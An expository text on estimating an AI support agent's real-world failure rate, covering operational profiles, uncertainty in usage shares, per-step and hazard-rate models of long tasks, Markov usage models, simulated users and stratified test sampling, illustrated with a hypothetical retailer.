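Users, external systems and the system itself can all start operations, according to *How is an Operational Profile Developed?* (1999), a slide on the Fone Follower example. Subscribers start only a tenth of Fone Follower's operations, by entering phone numbers. The telephone network starts 89% by delivering calls, and most of the remainder are checks that the service runs on its own database. An analyst who only asked subscribers how they use the service would have missed most of its operations. The retailer's agent might likewise get work from a warehouse system that reports a lost parcel, or from its own reminder to check that a refund arrived.

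Musa also recommended using the profile to divide up testing effort. According to the 1993 article's abstract, a team that tests in proportion to use, and has to stop early, will have reached the highest reliability practically achievable in the time. *A Statistical Analysis of Operational Profile Driven Testing* (2016) notes that nobody had proved or refuted that claim. An exercise in Williams's tutorial gives some reason to doubt it. A program has two operations, one with 90% of the use and one with 10%. Each contains ten faults, and the team has ten hours to remove faults at one an hour. If the team splits its time equally, 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 5 = 5 faults remain, weighted by use. If it splits the time nine to one, as the profile suggests, 1.8 remain. If it spends all ten hours on the busier operation, an option the exercise leaves out, only 1.0 remains. This casts doubt on using the profile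 to schedule repairs, but estimating reliability still requires the profile.

### Task classes for an agent

For conventional programs, Williams's rule of thumb is to list two operations separately if they differ by more than about 100 lines of code. That doesn't work for an agent, which can run the same model and code on every request. It makes more sense to separate requests on which the agent is likely to fail at different rates. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) suggests grouping requests by features that predict difficulty, such as the type of task and the evidence available to the agent.

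Those features have to be visible before the run, or nobody can sort a log of past requests into the classes or tell which class a new request belongs to. Tunctürk and colleagues ran into this problem with agents that read web pages about chemicals and returned the official hazard statements for each substance. The researchers divided nine substances into those with one hazard statement and those with two or more. But the number of statements is part of the answer the agent has to find, so a company could not sort its list of substances this way beforehand. The researchers acknowledge this and suggest that a real log would need a stand-in, such as the size of the molecule. They assumed a profile of 20% and 80% rather than estimating one.

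The retailer's class of "unusual or combined requests" could go wrong in the same way. If support staff call a request unusual only after the agent has made a mess of it, the class will consist of failures, and its failure rate will be 100% by definition. A usable rule would be that a request belongs in the class if the first message asks for two or more things, or for something outside the other three classes. A shopper might still open with an order-status question and move on to disputing a charge. The retailer can keep that conversation under order status or count it as combined, as long as it treats the log and the test tasks alike. (How later messages depend on the agent's replies is a matter for tests of tasks with many steps.)

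The type of request is only one of the things that affect an agent's chance of failure:

- **State of the data.** Missing or contradictory records made disputed charges harder in the earlier example. The shopper's message may look the same whether or not the records are in order, so the retailer has to look up their state at the time of the request.
- **Tools and permissions.** The payment service may be down, the shopper may not be logged in, or the refund may exceed the amount the agent can approve.
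- **Language.** A shop in Belgium will get messages in Dutch, French and English, sometimes within one conversation.
- **Length.** One shopper sends six words and another pastes in a chain of twenty emails.
- **Earlier conversation.** On a second contact about the same refund, the agent also has to deal with whatever someone promised the first time.

Zhao would add the user's expertise and the types of document involved.

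Tools and permissions need some care because they are also part of the agent's version. Juhlin (1992), in *Implementing operational profiles to measure system reliability*, faced a similar problem with an AT&T office switchboard that customers set up and used in many different ways. Juhlin split the operational profile into a configuration profile, which describes how customers set up the product, and a usage profile, which describes what they do with it. A vendor who sells one agent to fifty retailers needs both. A single retailer has one configuration, so it can treat its fixed permissions as part of the version and include in the profile only what varies from request to request, such as an outage.

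Each extra dimension leaves fewer requests in each combination. Four types of request, two states of the records, three languages, two lengths and two kinds of contact (first or repeat) make 96 combinations, so a log of 200 requests has about two for each. The retailer could estimate each dimension separately and multiply the shares, but that works only if the dimensions are independent. Suppose 10% of its messages are in French and 15% of all requests are disputes. Multiplying gives 1.5% for French disputes. If French-speaking shoppers mostly order from abroad and 30% of their messages are disputes, the true share is 3%. Luqi and colleagues therefore recommend estimating such dependencies directly with conditional probabilities.

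For a continuous quantity such as message length, they suggest choosing bands that each contain the same number of recorded cases. Four bands of 50 requests would give equally reliable estimates, whereas bands of equal width might leave only three requests in the band for the longest messages. The simplest way to reduce the work is to leave out distinctions that don't affect how often the agent fails. The retailer may need a small trial to identify these.

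### Where the usage data come from

Operational profiles work well for telephone exchanges because the exchanges handle every call and can count them. *Less understood domains*, a slide from a University of Washington course, describes profiles as "harder to divine" for packaged software, where accountants and college students may use the same spreadsheet. A support agent falls somewhere between the two, because the retailer has records, but they mostly show customers dealing with people rather than with an agent. Even for conventional software, Musa expected most companies to start with estimates. In the five-level maturity model, companies at the lowest level divide their effort equally among functions, and only those at the highest level measure operational profiles in the field.

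Ticket queues are a good place to start, since they contain real requests in customers' own words. They leave out people who phoned, found the answer on the website or gave up. Suppose disputed charges make up 15% of all requests, and half of them come in by phone while everything else comes in writing. Disputes then make up only 8% of tickets (7.5 of every 92.5). A retailer that relies on tickets but plans to let the agent handle both channels will underestimate how often its hardest common type of request occurs by almost half. The category on a ticket is also unreliable if a busy employee picked it from a menu. Reading a random sample of tickets and classifying them again takes longer but avoids that problem.

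*Logs of the work as people do it now* contain more detail, including which records an employee opened, which refunds went out and how long the work took. The retailer can use them to learn how often order records are incomplete. But employees also do things that the logs don't capture, such as recognising a regular customer, correcting an order number with two digits swapped, or asking the colleague at the next desk. A task therefore looks simpler in the log than it will be for an agent that has only the written record.

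*Logs of an earlier agent* come closest to the new agent's situation, and the retailer may later be able to replay them as tests. They cover only what reached that agent, so if the retailer sent disputes straight to its staff, the logs contain hardly any. Shoppers may also have stopped asking for things the old agent did badly, or learned to write to it in short commands. Zhao warns that feedback in deployment records can be selective, that important groups of tasks may have few examples, and that privacy limits what an assessor can learn about individual users.

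*Interviews* may be the only source for a new service. Williams recommends consulting expected users and marketing staff, and having at least one expert for each kind of initiator review the list of operations. To find how often each operation occurs, Williams prefers system logs or existing business data, and uses expert estimates only when neither is available. One way to get these estimates is the Delphi method, in which experts make estimates separately, see a summary of the others' and revise their own. Preferring data for the rates makes sense because employees may well overestimate how often memorable, irritating tasks occur, although they can name a task that comes up once a year, which a month's log would probably miss.

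*Public conversation datasets* are the least suitable source for estimating the share of each kind of request. They mostly record people talking to general-purpose chatbots, without the retailer's catalogue, order database or refund rules. Zhao regards such a dataset as only a proxy until someone establishes how it relates to the use in question. These datasets could still provide examples of how people phrase a complaint.

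Past records also can't account for how people's behavior may change once the agent exists. If the agent answers in seconds at midnight, shoppers may ask about their parcels twice as often. Every 100 old requests would then become 150, with order-status requests rising from 50 to 100, or from 50% to 67% of the total. The agent's failure rate would fall from 7.2% to 5.1%, but the number of failures would rise from 7.2 to 7.7 for every 100 old requests. Usage could also shift the other way, since shoppers may send more disputes if they discover that the agent approves refunds more readily than employees did.

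The retailer can't observe these effects before launch, but it can plan for them. Luqi and colleagues advise analysts to list the differences between the historical setting and the new one, adjust the affected parts of the profile, and compare the prediction with new data once available. They also note that testers often want a worst-case profile as well as a normal one. For the retailer, that might be a sale week with twice the usual share of disputes.

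Zhao proposes judging a profile by whether it helps predict later operation. The retailer can run a simple version of this test by building its profile from the January to March records and checking it against April. If disputes are 15% of requests, a batch of 400 from April should contain about 60, with a standard deviation of 7. Ninety would be far more than chance would explain, and the retailer would need to find out whether use had changed or the first log was incomplete. Zhao also wants each profile to include a date, a list of known gaps, and a list of the changes that will trigger an update.

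### How closely a log pins down the shares

Suppose the retailer reads a log of *M* requests and finds *m* in a certain class. The obvious estimate of the class's share is *m*/*M*. Tunctürk and colleagues recommend a range instead, which they take from a method called the imprecise Dirichlet model:

*m* / (*s* + *M*) ≤ expected share ≤ (*m* + *s*) / (*s* + *M*)

The method in effect adds *s* imaginary requests to the log, to represent what the assessor might have believed before reading it. In an ordinary Bayesian analysis, the assessor has to specify how these requests are spread over the classes. The imprecise model instead gives a lower bound for each class, calculated as if none of the imaginary requests belonged to it, and an upper bound, calculated as if all of them did. The assessor chooses only *s*, usually a small number such as 1 or 2.

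If 10 of the 200 requests in a log are unusual and *s* = 2, the range for the share of unusual requests is 10/202 to 12/202, or 5.0% to 5.9%. The range is *s*/(*s* + *M*) wide, about one percentage point, for every class. Order status requests, which make up 100 of the 200, have a range of 49.5% to 50.5%. One point hardly matters for a share that large, but it is about a fifth of the share of unusual requests.

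Even so, 5.0% to 5.9% makes the log look more informative than it is. The two ends are expected values, and the distance between them reflects only the choice of prior belief. Another 200 requests from the same shoppers might easily have included 6 unusual ones, or 15. An ordinary 95% confidence interval allows for that kind of luck:

| Requests in the log | Unusual requests found | Range from the formula (*s* = 2) | 95% confidence interval |
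|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 4.5% to 13.6% | 0.1% to 24.9% |
| 200 | 10 | 5.0% to 5.9% | 2.4% to 9.0% |
| 2,000 | 100 | 5.0% to 5.1% | 4.1% to 6.0% |

The uncertainty in a class's estimated share depends mostly on how many requests of that class are in the log, so the shares of rare classes are harder to estimate. To estimate a share to within a fifth of its true value, at 95% confidence, the retailer needs to read about 100 requests in total if the class makes up half of its traffic, about 1,800 if it makes up 5%, and about 19,000 if it makes up 0.5%. Reports of stolen gift cards, for example, might make up 0.5% of requests. A log of 200 requests would then have a 37% chance of containing none, and finding none is compatible with a share as high as 1.5%.

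These calculations assume that the requests are independent and correctly classified. A delivery strike can fill a week's log with the same complaint, so 200 requests spread over a year are more informative than 200 from one Monday. Classification errors also distort the shares of small classes proportionally more. If a reader wrongly marks 3 of the 100 order-status questions as unusual, the order-status share falls only from 50% to 48.5%, while the unusual share rises from 5% to 6.5%.

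For rare tasks with serious consequences, Zhao suggests collecting cases deliberately, as long as the analysis accounts for how they were found. The retailer could search two years of tickets for the words "gift card" and "stolen", read the results, and divide the number of relevant tickets by the total for those years. The search would miss shoppers who used other words, so the result would be an underestimate. For small groups of users, Zhao proposes partial pooling, a statistical method that moves a group's estimate towards the overall average, and moves it further when the group has less data. If the retailer's Dutch shop has only 40 requests and 6 are unusual, the pooled estimate will fall between the shop's 15% and the overall 5%.

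### One request in many wordings

Even a perfect list of tasks and their shares would not describe everything that affects an agent. Two shoppers can want the same return, with the same records and permissions, and the agent can succeed for one and fail for the other because they wrote their requests differently. Conventional software is often designed to remove such differences. Zhao gives the example of a calculator that ignores spaces and so treats "17+25" and "17 + 25" as the same sum. A language model receives them as different inputs and is not guaranteed to give the same answer.

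The profile therefore needs a second distribution, for the ways in which users express each task. If *K*(*x* | *d*) is the probability that a user with task *d* writes it in form *x*, and *f*(*x*) is the chance that the agent fails on that form, the failure probability for the task is

*p*(*d*) = Σ *K*(*x* | *d*) *f*(*x*)

Take the retailer's simple returns, where the agent fails 4% of the time, and suppose that shoppers write in three ways:

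| How the shopper writes | Share of simple returns | Failure probability | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full sentences with an order number | 70% | 1% | 0.70 points |
| Short fragments | 25% | 7% | 1.75 points |
| A pasted chain of emails | 5% | 31% | 1.55 points |
| All simple returns | 100% | | 4.0% |

If the vendor's engineers write the test messages themselves, in full sentences and with the order number at the top, they will measure a failure rate of 1%. A shop where the three shares are 40%, 40% and 20% will see a failure rate of 9.4% for the same returns.

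The 76-point spread that Sclar and colleagues found between prompt formats is relevant to this part of the profile, but it is best treated as a historical result. They tested a model released in 2023, using prompts that included a few worked examples to imitate, which shoppers don't give a support agent. Zhao also cites a study by Zhou and colleagues of the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families of models. In that study, versions trained to follow instructions were more stable across prompts and right more often than versions without that training, but they declined fewer questions and gave more wrong answers that sounded plausible. Neither result provides a number for a current agent, so a buyer has to measure how much changes in the prompt affect the version it intends to use.

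A format that makes requests fail 76 percentage points more often adds 0.76 points to the total failure rate if it appears in one request out of a hundred, and 19 points if it appears in one out of four.

Real messages from the retailer's log already contain the variation in wording, in the right proportions. Anyone who tests on a random sample of them should not add a further allowance for wording, because that would count the same failures twice. Testers need to make the second distribution explicit when they write the messages themselves or when privacy rules prevent them from using the originals. Zhao suggests learning it from users' edits to their own requests, from different expressions of the same request in past records, and from exercises in which people put a given task in their own words.

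Having a language model generate paraphrases is cheaper, but the paraphrases may not resemble what shoppers write, and some may change the task. "Cancel my return" and "return my cancelled order" share most of their words but are different requests. An automatic measure of similarity therefore can't determine whether two messages are equivalent, so a person has to check.

The retailer will often know the main ways of writing a request but not how common each one is. It can then calculate the failure rate for every mix it considers plausible and use the highest, a cautious approach that Zhao also recommends. If pasted email chains might make up 5% to 10% of simple returns, with any increase replacing requests written in full sentences, the failure rate for simple returns is between 4.0% and 5.5%, and the retailer would plan on 5.5%.

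## Testing tasks that take many steps

The shares and wordings in an operational profile mostly describe how a task begins. The retailer's agent may then need ten steps to settle a disputed charge, including asking for an order number, finding the order, comparing the amounts and checking the refund rules. If any wrong step ruins the task and steps fail independently, an agent with a success rate of *q* per step completes *n* steps with probability *q*^*n*, the same formula as for a series of tasks. At 95% per step, it completes ten steps with probability 0.95^10, or about 60%.

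*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) rearranges the formula to give the number of steps an agent can complete with success rate *s*, which is ln *s* / ln *q*, where *q* is the success rate per step. At 99% per step, an agent has an even chance of completing 69 steps, and at 99.5%, 138. Halving the error rate per step doubles the number of steps the agent can complete at a given success rate.

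The retailer's agent fails on 20% of disputed charges. If a dispute takes ten steps, each step succeeds about 97.8% of the time, and a demonstration that stopped after the first two steps would go well 96% of the time.

### Recovery and clustering

The formula holds only if the agent never repairs a mistake. But an agent may mistype an order number, get an error message from the database and try again. If it repairs half of its errors, a 5% error rate per step effectively becomes 2.5%, and the success rate over ten steps rises from 60% to 78%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), from the research organisation METR, compared failed runs of older and newer models and found that the newer ones were much better at adapting to mistakes instead of repeating them.

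Errors also cluster in particular tasks. Suppose the agent makes no errors in nine disputes out of ten, and in the tenth each step has a 50% chance of failing. The average step still succeeds 95% of the time, but the agent now completes 90% of ten-step disputes. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an agent running GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a skilled person between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had had a 50% chance of success on every task, all six runs (METR's usual number) would have had the same result on only about 3% of tasks.

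Within a single run, one error can make the next more likely. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each of a set of five-letter words, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time, but by the fifteenth turn even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its attempts. The researchers then edited the models' past answers in the conversation history so that a chosen share were wrong. The larger that share, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, and larger models were affected too.

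Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not show this effect, so it may matter less for current agents, many of which run on reasoning models. But Sinha and colleagues also report it in more realistic agent benchmarks.

### The constant-hazard model

It is often impossible to count an agent's steps in a consistent way, so METR measures a task by how long it takes a skilled person. It then finds the length at which an agent succeeds half the time, called its 50% horizon. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of that human time. This is known as a constant hazard, and it makes success decay like a radioactive substance:

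*S*(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

where *t* is the length of the task and *h* is the 50% horizon. Doubling the length squares the success rate, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing Monday's and Tuesday's. The length it can complete with 80% success is ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.322 times *h*, or about a third.

In METR's data, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, about a quarter as long. Ord considered this close enough to the constant-hazard model's prediction, given the noise. Across models, though, the 80% horizons in the METR paper were a quarter to a sixth of the 50% horizons, consistently shorter than the constant-hazard model predicts.

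In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant hazard after a reanalysis of METR's data with the Weibull curve:

*S*(*t*) = exp(−(*t*/*c*)^*k*)

Here *c* sets the scale and *k* the shape. The hazard is constant if *k* = 1, falls as the task goes on if *k* is below 1, and rises if *k* is above 1. The fitted values clustered around 0.6 for agents and were about 0.37 for people. For an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour, the two curves predict very different things:

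| | Constant hazard | Weibull with *k* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Longest task at 80% success | 19 minutes | 9 minutes |
| Longest task at 90% success | 9 minutes | 2.6 minutes |
| Longest task at 99% success | 52 seconds | 3 seconds |
| Success on a four-hour task | 6% | 20% |

METR uses a third curve, the log-logistic, which fits about as well as the Weibull. According to Ord, it gives a 99% horizon about twenty times as long as the Weibull does. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, all of them very short. A buyer who needs 99% success therefore can't use a published 50% horizon to work out how long a task can be.

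A mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce a curve with *k* below 1, as Ord noted in 2025, so even a perfect fit would not prove that agents become less likely to fail as they proceed. Suppose half of all tasks have a half-life of 15 minutes and half have one of four hours, with a constant hazard in each group. The agent then completes 45% of one-hour tasks and 36% of two-hour tasks, but a single constant hazard fitted to the one-hour result would predict only 20% for two-hour tasks. The hazard seems to fall because most of the successes on long tasks come from the easy group. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, an online post, goes further and treats a task's length as a measure of its difficulty, which explains the curve without any build-up of risk.

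*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Ruiqi Zhao, 2026) proves that no Weibull or log-logistic curve of success against task length can rule out a hazard that rises within each task. The hazard is the agent's risk of failing at each moment, given that it hasn't failed yet. Repeated runs of the same task provide more information. If each task has its own difficulty and a constant hazard, two runs of a one-hour task should both succeed as often as a single run of a two-hour task succeeds. If the single-run success rate falls to that level on tasks shorter than two hours, the hazard rises. In the main analysis of METR's newer data, this happened at about 1.6 hours for the median model, but at nearly 2 hours when Zhao used only tasks whose lengths were estimated rather than timed. None of the formal tests found a falling hazard.

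This reasoning assumes that the opening steps of a long task are as hard as the same steps on their own. Zhao tested this assumption with chains of simple arithmetic in which each result feeds into the next. Qwen3-8B, with reasoning switched on, got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when those were the whole task, and in 573 of 800 when the task continued to step 48. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, did 31.5 percentage points worse on the first 48 steps when the task had 96. Much of the effect came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. These were two small models on an artificial task that involved no tools, so the size of the drop may not carry over to agents. Because of this result, though, the retailer should test whole disputes, at the length customers bring them, rather than test the parts separately and multiply the results.

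### Sampling whole sequences of use

By the 1980s, Harlan Mills and colleagues at IBM had developed Cleanroom, a method that tested software on complete sequences of use and treated each sequence as one test, as this section does with each task. Programmers checked their code by reasoning and review, without running it. A separate team then ran statistical tests on randomly drawn sequences and certified the program's reliability from the failures.

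This kind of sampler needs probabilities for what users do next. Whittaker and Thomason (1994), in *A Markov Chain Model for Statistical Software Testing*, pointed out that a single list of inputs with fixed probabilities is not enough, because the likely next input depends on what has already happened. They used a Markov chain instead, a set of states with a probability for each move from one state to the next. This description of how people use the software is called a *usage model*.

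One example is a menu program with five items: select a project, enter data, analyse data, print a report, and exit. The user moves the cursor with the arrow keys and presses Enter. The middle three items do nothing until the user has selected a project, so the tester has to track both the cursor's position and whether a project has been selected. Five positions, each with or without a project, give ten states, and the other screens, the start and the end bring the total to sixteen. Each key press is a transition between states. The tester estimates the probability of each transition by counting moves in logs of a prototype or earlier version. If nothing is known about usage, the tester treats all transitions out of a state as equally likely. A random walk from start to end then produces one test case.

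Before running any tests, the tester can use the chain to estimate how much testing is needed. With probabilities estimated from usage counts, a sequence in the menu program averages 20.1 inputs, with a standard deviation of 15.8. It takes about 12 sequences to visit every state and 36 to use every transition, or 21 and 63 minutes at five seconds per input. Two sample tests using random sequences took 40 and 26 sequences to cover every transition.

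Whittaker and Thomason record the results in a second chain, which starts as a copy of the first with all its counts at zero. The tester adds one to a transition's count each time a test sequence uses it. When the program fails, the tester inserts a new failure state at that point, with a transition to the end state if the failure stopped the program, or to the next state if it did not. From the second chain, the tester can calculate the probability of getting from start to end without a failure and the average number of steps between failures. After a repair, the counts for the new version start from zero.

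Their rule for when to stop compares the two chains:

*D* = Σᵢ πᵢ Σⱼ *pᵢⱼ* log₂(*pᵢⱼ* / *p̂ᵢⱼ*)

In this formula, *pᵢⱼ* is the probability of moving from state *i* to state *j* in the usage model, *p̂ᵢⱼ* is the observed share of such moves in the test, and πᵢ is the long-run share of time spent in state *i*. *D* is zero only when the two chains match, and the tester can't compute it until every transition has occurred at least once. Testing can stop when *D* is below a chosen threshold and hardly changes. A failure raises *D* because it lowers the observed shares of the normal transitions, and *D* comes down again only after many successful sequences.

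The rule shows when the test resembles the usage model, but it doesn't show that the failure rate is acceptable. A fault that affects one sequence in 200 has an 82% chance of not appearing in 40 sequences. The rule also suits programs that engineers repair. If an unchanged agent fails after 10% of its visits to some state, *D* will level off above zero however long the test runs.

### A usage model for the support agent

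For disputed charges, the retailer could build a small chain from the customer's side of the conversation. The rows below are the customer's current message, and the columns show what happens next:

| Current message | Right order number | Wrong order number | Changes the request | Finishes | Gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks | 70% | 20% | 5% | – | 5% |
| Gives the right number | – | – | 15% | 75% | 10% |
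| Gives a wrong number | 60% | 15% | 5% | – | 20% |
| Changes the request | 50% | 10% | – | 30% | 10% |

A random walk might produce a customer who asks for a refund, gives the number of a different order, corrects it, decides on an exchange instead, and finishes. A tester writes messages for these steps and checks what the agent did. With these invented probabilities, the average conversation has 2.4 customer messages, and 22% end with the customer giving up. About 3.6% contain a wrong number followed at some point by a changed request, so a sample of 200 conversations would include about seven. An agent that has already opened the wrong order could easily fail on that combination, and a vendor would be unlikely to include it in a demonstration script. The rarest transition, from a wrong number straight to a changed request, takes about 78 conversations on average to appear.

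This method works less well for agents than for menus, partly because an agent can answer the same message in many ways, whereas pressing Enter on a given menu item always leads to the same screen. The agent's answer also affects what the customer does next. Someone who has typed a wrong number will probably correct it if the agent replies that no such order exists, but may give up if the agent insists on discussing someone else's parcel. The 20% in the table therefore depends on both the customers and whoever was answering them when the retailer collected its log, and it would change with a better or worse agent. A prewritten script has the same problem, because it contains no reply for an agent that asks for the date of purchase instead of the order number.

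In a Markov chain, the next state also depends only on the current one. A customer who has given two wrong numbers is probably closer to giving up than one who has given only one, but the table has the same probabilities for both. The retailer can add a separate state for the second wrong number, but that leaves less data for each state. In a log of 200 conversations, about 52 messages would contain a wrong number, and only about 8 of those would be the second in a row. Even the 20% estimate from those 52 messages could easily be off by ten percentage points.

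### Simulated users

Most current tests of conversational agents use a *simulated user*, a second language model that plays the customer. It receives a description of the customer's situation and goal and answers each of the agent's messages, so the agent gets a reply whatever it writes. In the benchmark τ-bench, for example, simulated customers ask an agent to change flights or return purchases, and a program checks whether the agent left the database in the right state. Such a test is only as realistic as its simulated customer, and several studies from 2026 have compared simulated customers with real people.

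The largest comparison of human and simulated users on τ-bench is *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026). In it, 451 people and 31 simulators played the customers in the same 165 airline and retail tasks, with the same GPT-5.2 agent. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) used 18 retail tasks, a GPT-4o agent, and participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. It sorted the tasks into six levels by how many of five runs with a simulated user had succeeded.

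Participants in both studies were playing a part, so they had no real reason to lose interest. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Liang Chen, 2026) instead used 2,790 real conversations between a sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of which ended in a payment. Chen gave a simulator the real conversation up to some point, asked it to write the customer's next message, and had the same model classify both that message and the one the customer actually sent.

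| Measure | Real people | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's success rate on 165 tasks (Zhou and colleagues) | 63.6% | up to 77.8% |
| Customer messages that were short (Zhou and colleagues) | 29.0% | 1.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Customer messages that were polite (Zhou and colleagues) | 15.3% | 49.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Success on tasks with no simulated successes (Seshadri and colleagues, US participants) | 30.8% | 0% |
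| Success on tasks at the 60% level (Seshadri and colleagues, US participants) | 39.0% | 60% |
| Messages resisting the sale, from customers who did not buy (Chen) | 25.1% | 13.5% |

The agent failed less often with most of the general-purpose simulators than with people. With the most favorable simulator, it failed on 22% of tasks, compared with 36% with human customers. Zhou and colleagues link this to simulator behavior that makes an agent's job easier, such as giving all the details at once and staying polite after a mistake. In a small trial on 50 tasks, telling the simulator to act more like the human participants brought some of its habits closer to theirs, but made the agent's success rates match the human results less closely.

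Errors can also cancel out in an average. The tasks in Seshadri and colleagues' study were spread evenly from 0% to 100% success with a simulated user, so the average was 50% by design. The agent's average with American participants was within 5 points of that, at 45.2%, but at a given level of difficulty the two rates differed by 15.1 points on average. Luck explains some of this at the bottom of the scale, since an agent that completes a task 20% of the time will fail five times in a row about a third of the time. Luck is less likely to explain the 21-point gap on tasks with a 60% success rate with the simulated user.

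The results also varied with who the customer was. The same agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among speakers aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, respectively. The choice of simulator mattered almost as much. On all 115 retail tasks, the agent's success rate was 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did. A vendor can therefore also inflate a score by trying several simulators and reporting only the best result.

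Chen's findings bear on the "gives up" column of the retailer's chain. Simulated customers behaved much like real customers who went on to pay, but when real non-buyers put the agent off or stopped answering, their simulated counterparts often asked about the price. Telling the simulator it could be impatient or uninterested reduced the average error but hardly changed the gap between buyers and non-buyers. The gap may be smaller in customer support, because someone with a disputed charge has more reason to persist than someone hearing a sales pitch. If it is not, a test with simulated customers will miss many conversations that fail because the customer leaves.

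A simulated user can make a task harder without being more realistic. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) describes models trained on the user's side of real conversations, and AI assistants did worse with them than with ordinary models playing the user. Zhou and colleagues tested one of these models, UserLM-8B, and the agent succeeded less often with it than with human users. They attribute this to UserLM-8B's trouble following its instructions, and it sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent. Stronger simulators also break their instructions. *UserProxyBench* (2026) found that the simulated user did this in nearly a quarter of successful runs on τ-bench tasks, so in some of those runs the agent may have completed a different task from the one intended.

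A simulator also needs to reproduce the agent's successes and failures with real users, not just sound human. *CUEing User Simulators* (Kantharuban and Mueller, 2026) compared several methods against 483 of the human conversations from the τ-bench study, and the methods that produced the most natural dialogue were not always the best at this. The paper's own method, which turns recorded sessions into instructions for the simulator, reproduced outcomes more closely than other methods based on personas.

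The retailer can combine the two approaches by drawing a path from its usage model and instructing a simulated customer to follow it while writing its own messages. It should then count how often the simulated customers actually gave a wrong number, changed the request or gave up, and compare those counts with its log. To measure the success rate, Zhou and colleagues recommend running the broad test with simulators and having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks. If the agent completes 90% of that set with simulated customers and 78% with people, the retailer should not expect a 90% success rate with real customers.

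## Drawing the test tasks and weighting the results

Suppose the retailer can afford to test its agent on 400 tasks, each run once. The simplest way to choose them is *simple random sampling*: draw 400 requests from the log, each with the same chance, and divide the number of failures by 400. The result is *unbiased*, which means it would be right on average if the retailer repeated the whole exercise many times. A single exercise will miss the true rate by some amount, and the *standard error* measures how large the miss typically is:

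√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*) = √(0.072 × 0.928 / 400) = 1.29 percentage points

Part of this error comes from chance variation in the number of unusual requests sampled. A random sample of 400 requests would contain 20 unusual ones on average, but 16 or 24 would not be surprising. Since the agent fails on half of the unusual requests, four too many would add almost half a percentage point to the estimated failure rate.

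*Stratified sampling* removes this kind of luck by fixing the number of tasks from each class beforehand. The retailer draws *nᵢ* tasks at random from class *i*, counts the *fᵢ* that fail, and weights each class by its share of use:

*p̂* = Σ *wᵢ* *fᵢ* / *nᵢ*, with standard error √(Σ *wᵢ*² *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*) / *nᵢ*)

If the shares are right and every class gets some tests, this estimate is unbiased however the retailer divides up the 400. The division affects only the precision:

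| Task class | Simple random | Proportional | Equal | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order status | about 200 | 200 | 100 | 103 |
| Simple returns | about 120 | 120 | 100 | 121 |
| Disputed charges | about 60 | 60 | 100 | 124 |
| Unusual or combined requests | about 20 | 20 | 100 | 52 |
| Standard error | 1.29 points | 1.15 points | 1.01 points | 0.97 points |

To find the optimal division, consider what one more test in a class is worth. It lowers the square of the standard error by about *wᵢ*²*pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*)/*nᵢ*². If that gain is larger in one class than in another, the retailer should move a test there, so at the optimum the gains are equal. That happens when the number of tests in each class is proportional to

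*wᵢ* √(*pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*))

Order status requests make up half of the traffic, but the agent nearly always handles them successfully, so a hundred tests are enough. Disputed charges are much rarer, but they get the most tests because their outcomes are much less predictable. A simple random sample would need about 714 tasks to match the precision of this allocation.

(The manual by Littlewood and Strigini prints this rule without the square root. Anyone who follows the printed version gets a standard error of 1.15 points, no better than proportional sampling. The manual also recommends more tests in classes where tests cost more. The correct rule divides by the square root of the cost, so a class that costs four times as much per test gets half as many as it otherwise would.)

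The gain is largest when the failures are concentrated in a small class. Littlewood and Strigini describe a program that fails only in a class that makes up 1% of use, where it fails one time in ten. If the tester allocates 1,000 tests in proportion to use, 10 go to that class. The tester then has a 35% chance of seeing no failures and a 26% chance of seeing at least two, which would suggest a failure rate at least twice the true one. If 100 of the 1,000 tests go to that class instead, the tester should see about 10 failures and has a 90% chance of seeing between 6 and 15.

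But the optimal rule requires the failure probabilities that the test is supposed to find. The retailer can use guesses or a small trial, but a trial of 25 order-status questions has a 78% chance of producing no failures, and the rule would then allot that class no further tests. A confident wrong guess is worse. If the engineers are sure that only the hard classes matter, and give each of those 180 tests and each easy class 20, the standard error is 1.79 points, well above that of a simple random sample. Littlewood and Strigini warn that many accepted hunches about where software fails have proved misleading. They think it may be best to leave the profile unchanged when the tester expects no failures.

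Running equal numbers of tests per class works almost as well here as the optimal allocation and requires no guesses. But it would not suit the other retailer, 80% of whose requests are about order status. There, 100 tests per class give a standard error of 0.86 points, compared with 0.81 for a simple random sample.

### Weighting single results

Suppose the retailer uses the optimal division and the agent fails on 1 order-status question, 5 simple returns, 25 disputed charges and 26 unusual requests. The agent failed 57 of 400 tasks, or 14%, but the weighted estimate is 7.2%. The retailer gets the same estimate if it weights each task by its type's share of use divided by that type's share of the test. Order-status questions are 50% of use and about 26% of the test, so each failure counts as 1.94 failures. Unusual requests are 5% of use and 13% of the test, so each failure counts as 0.38.

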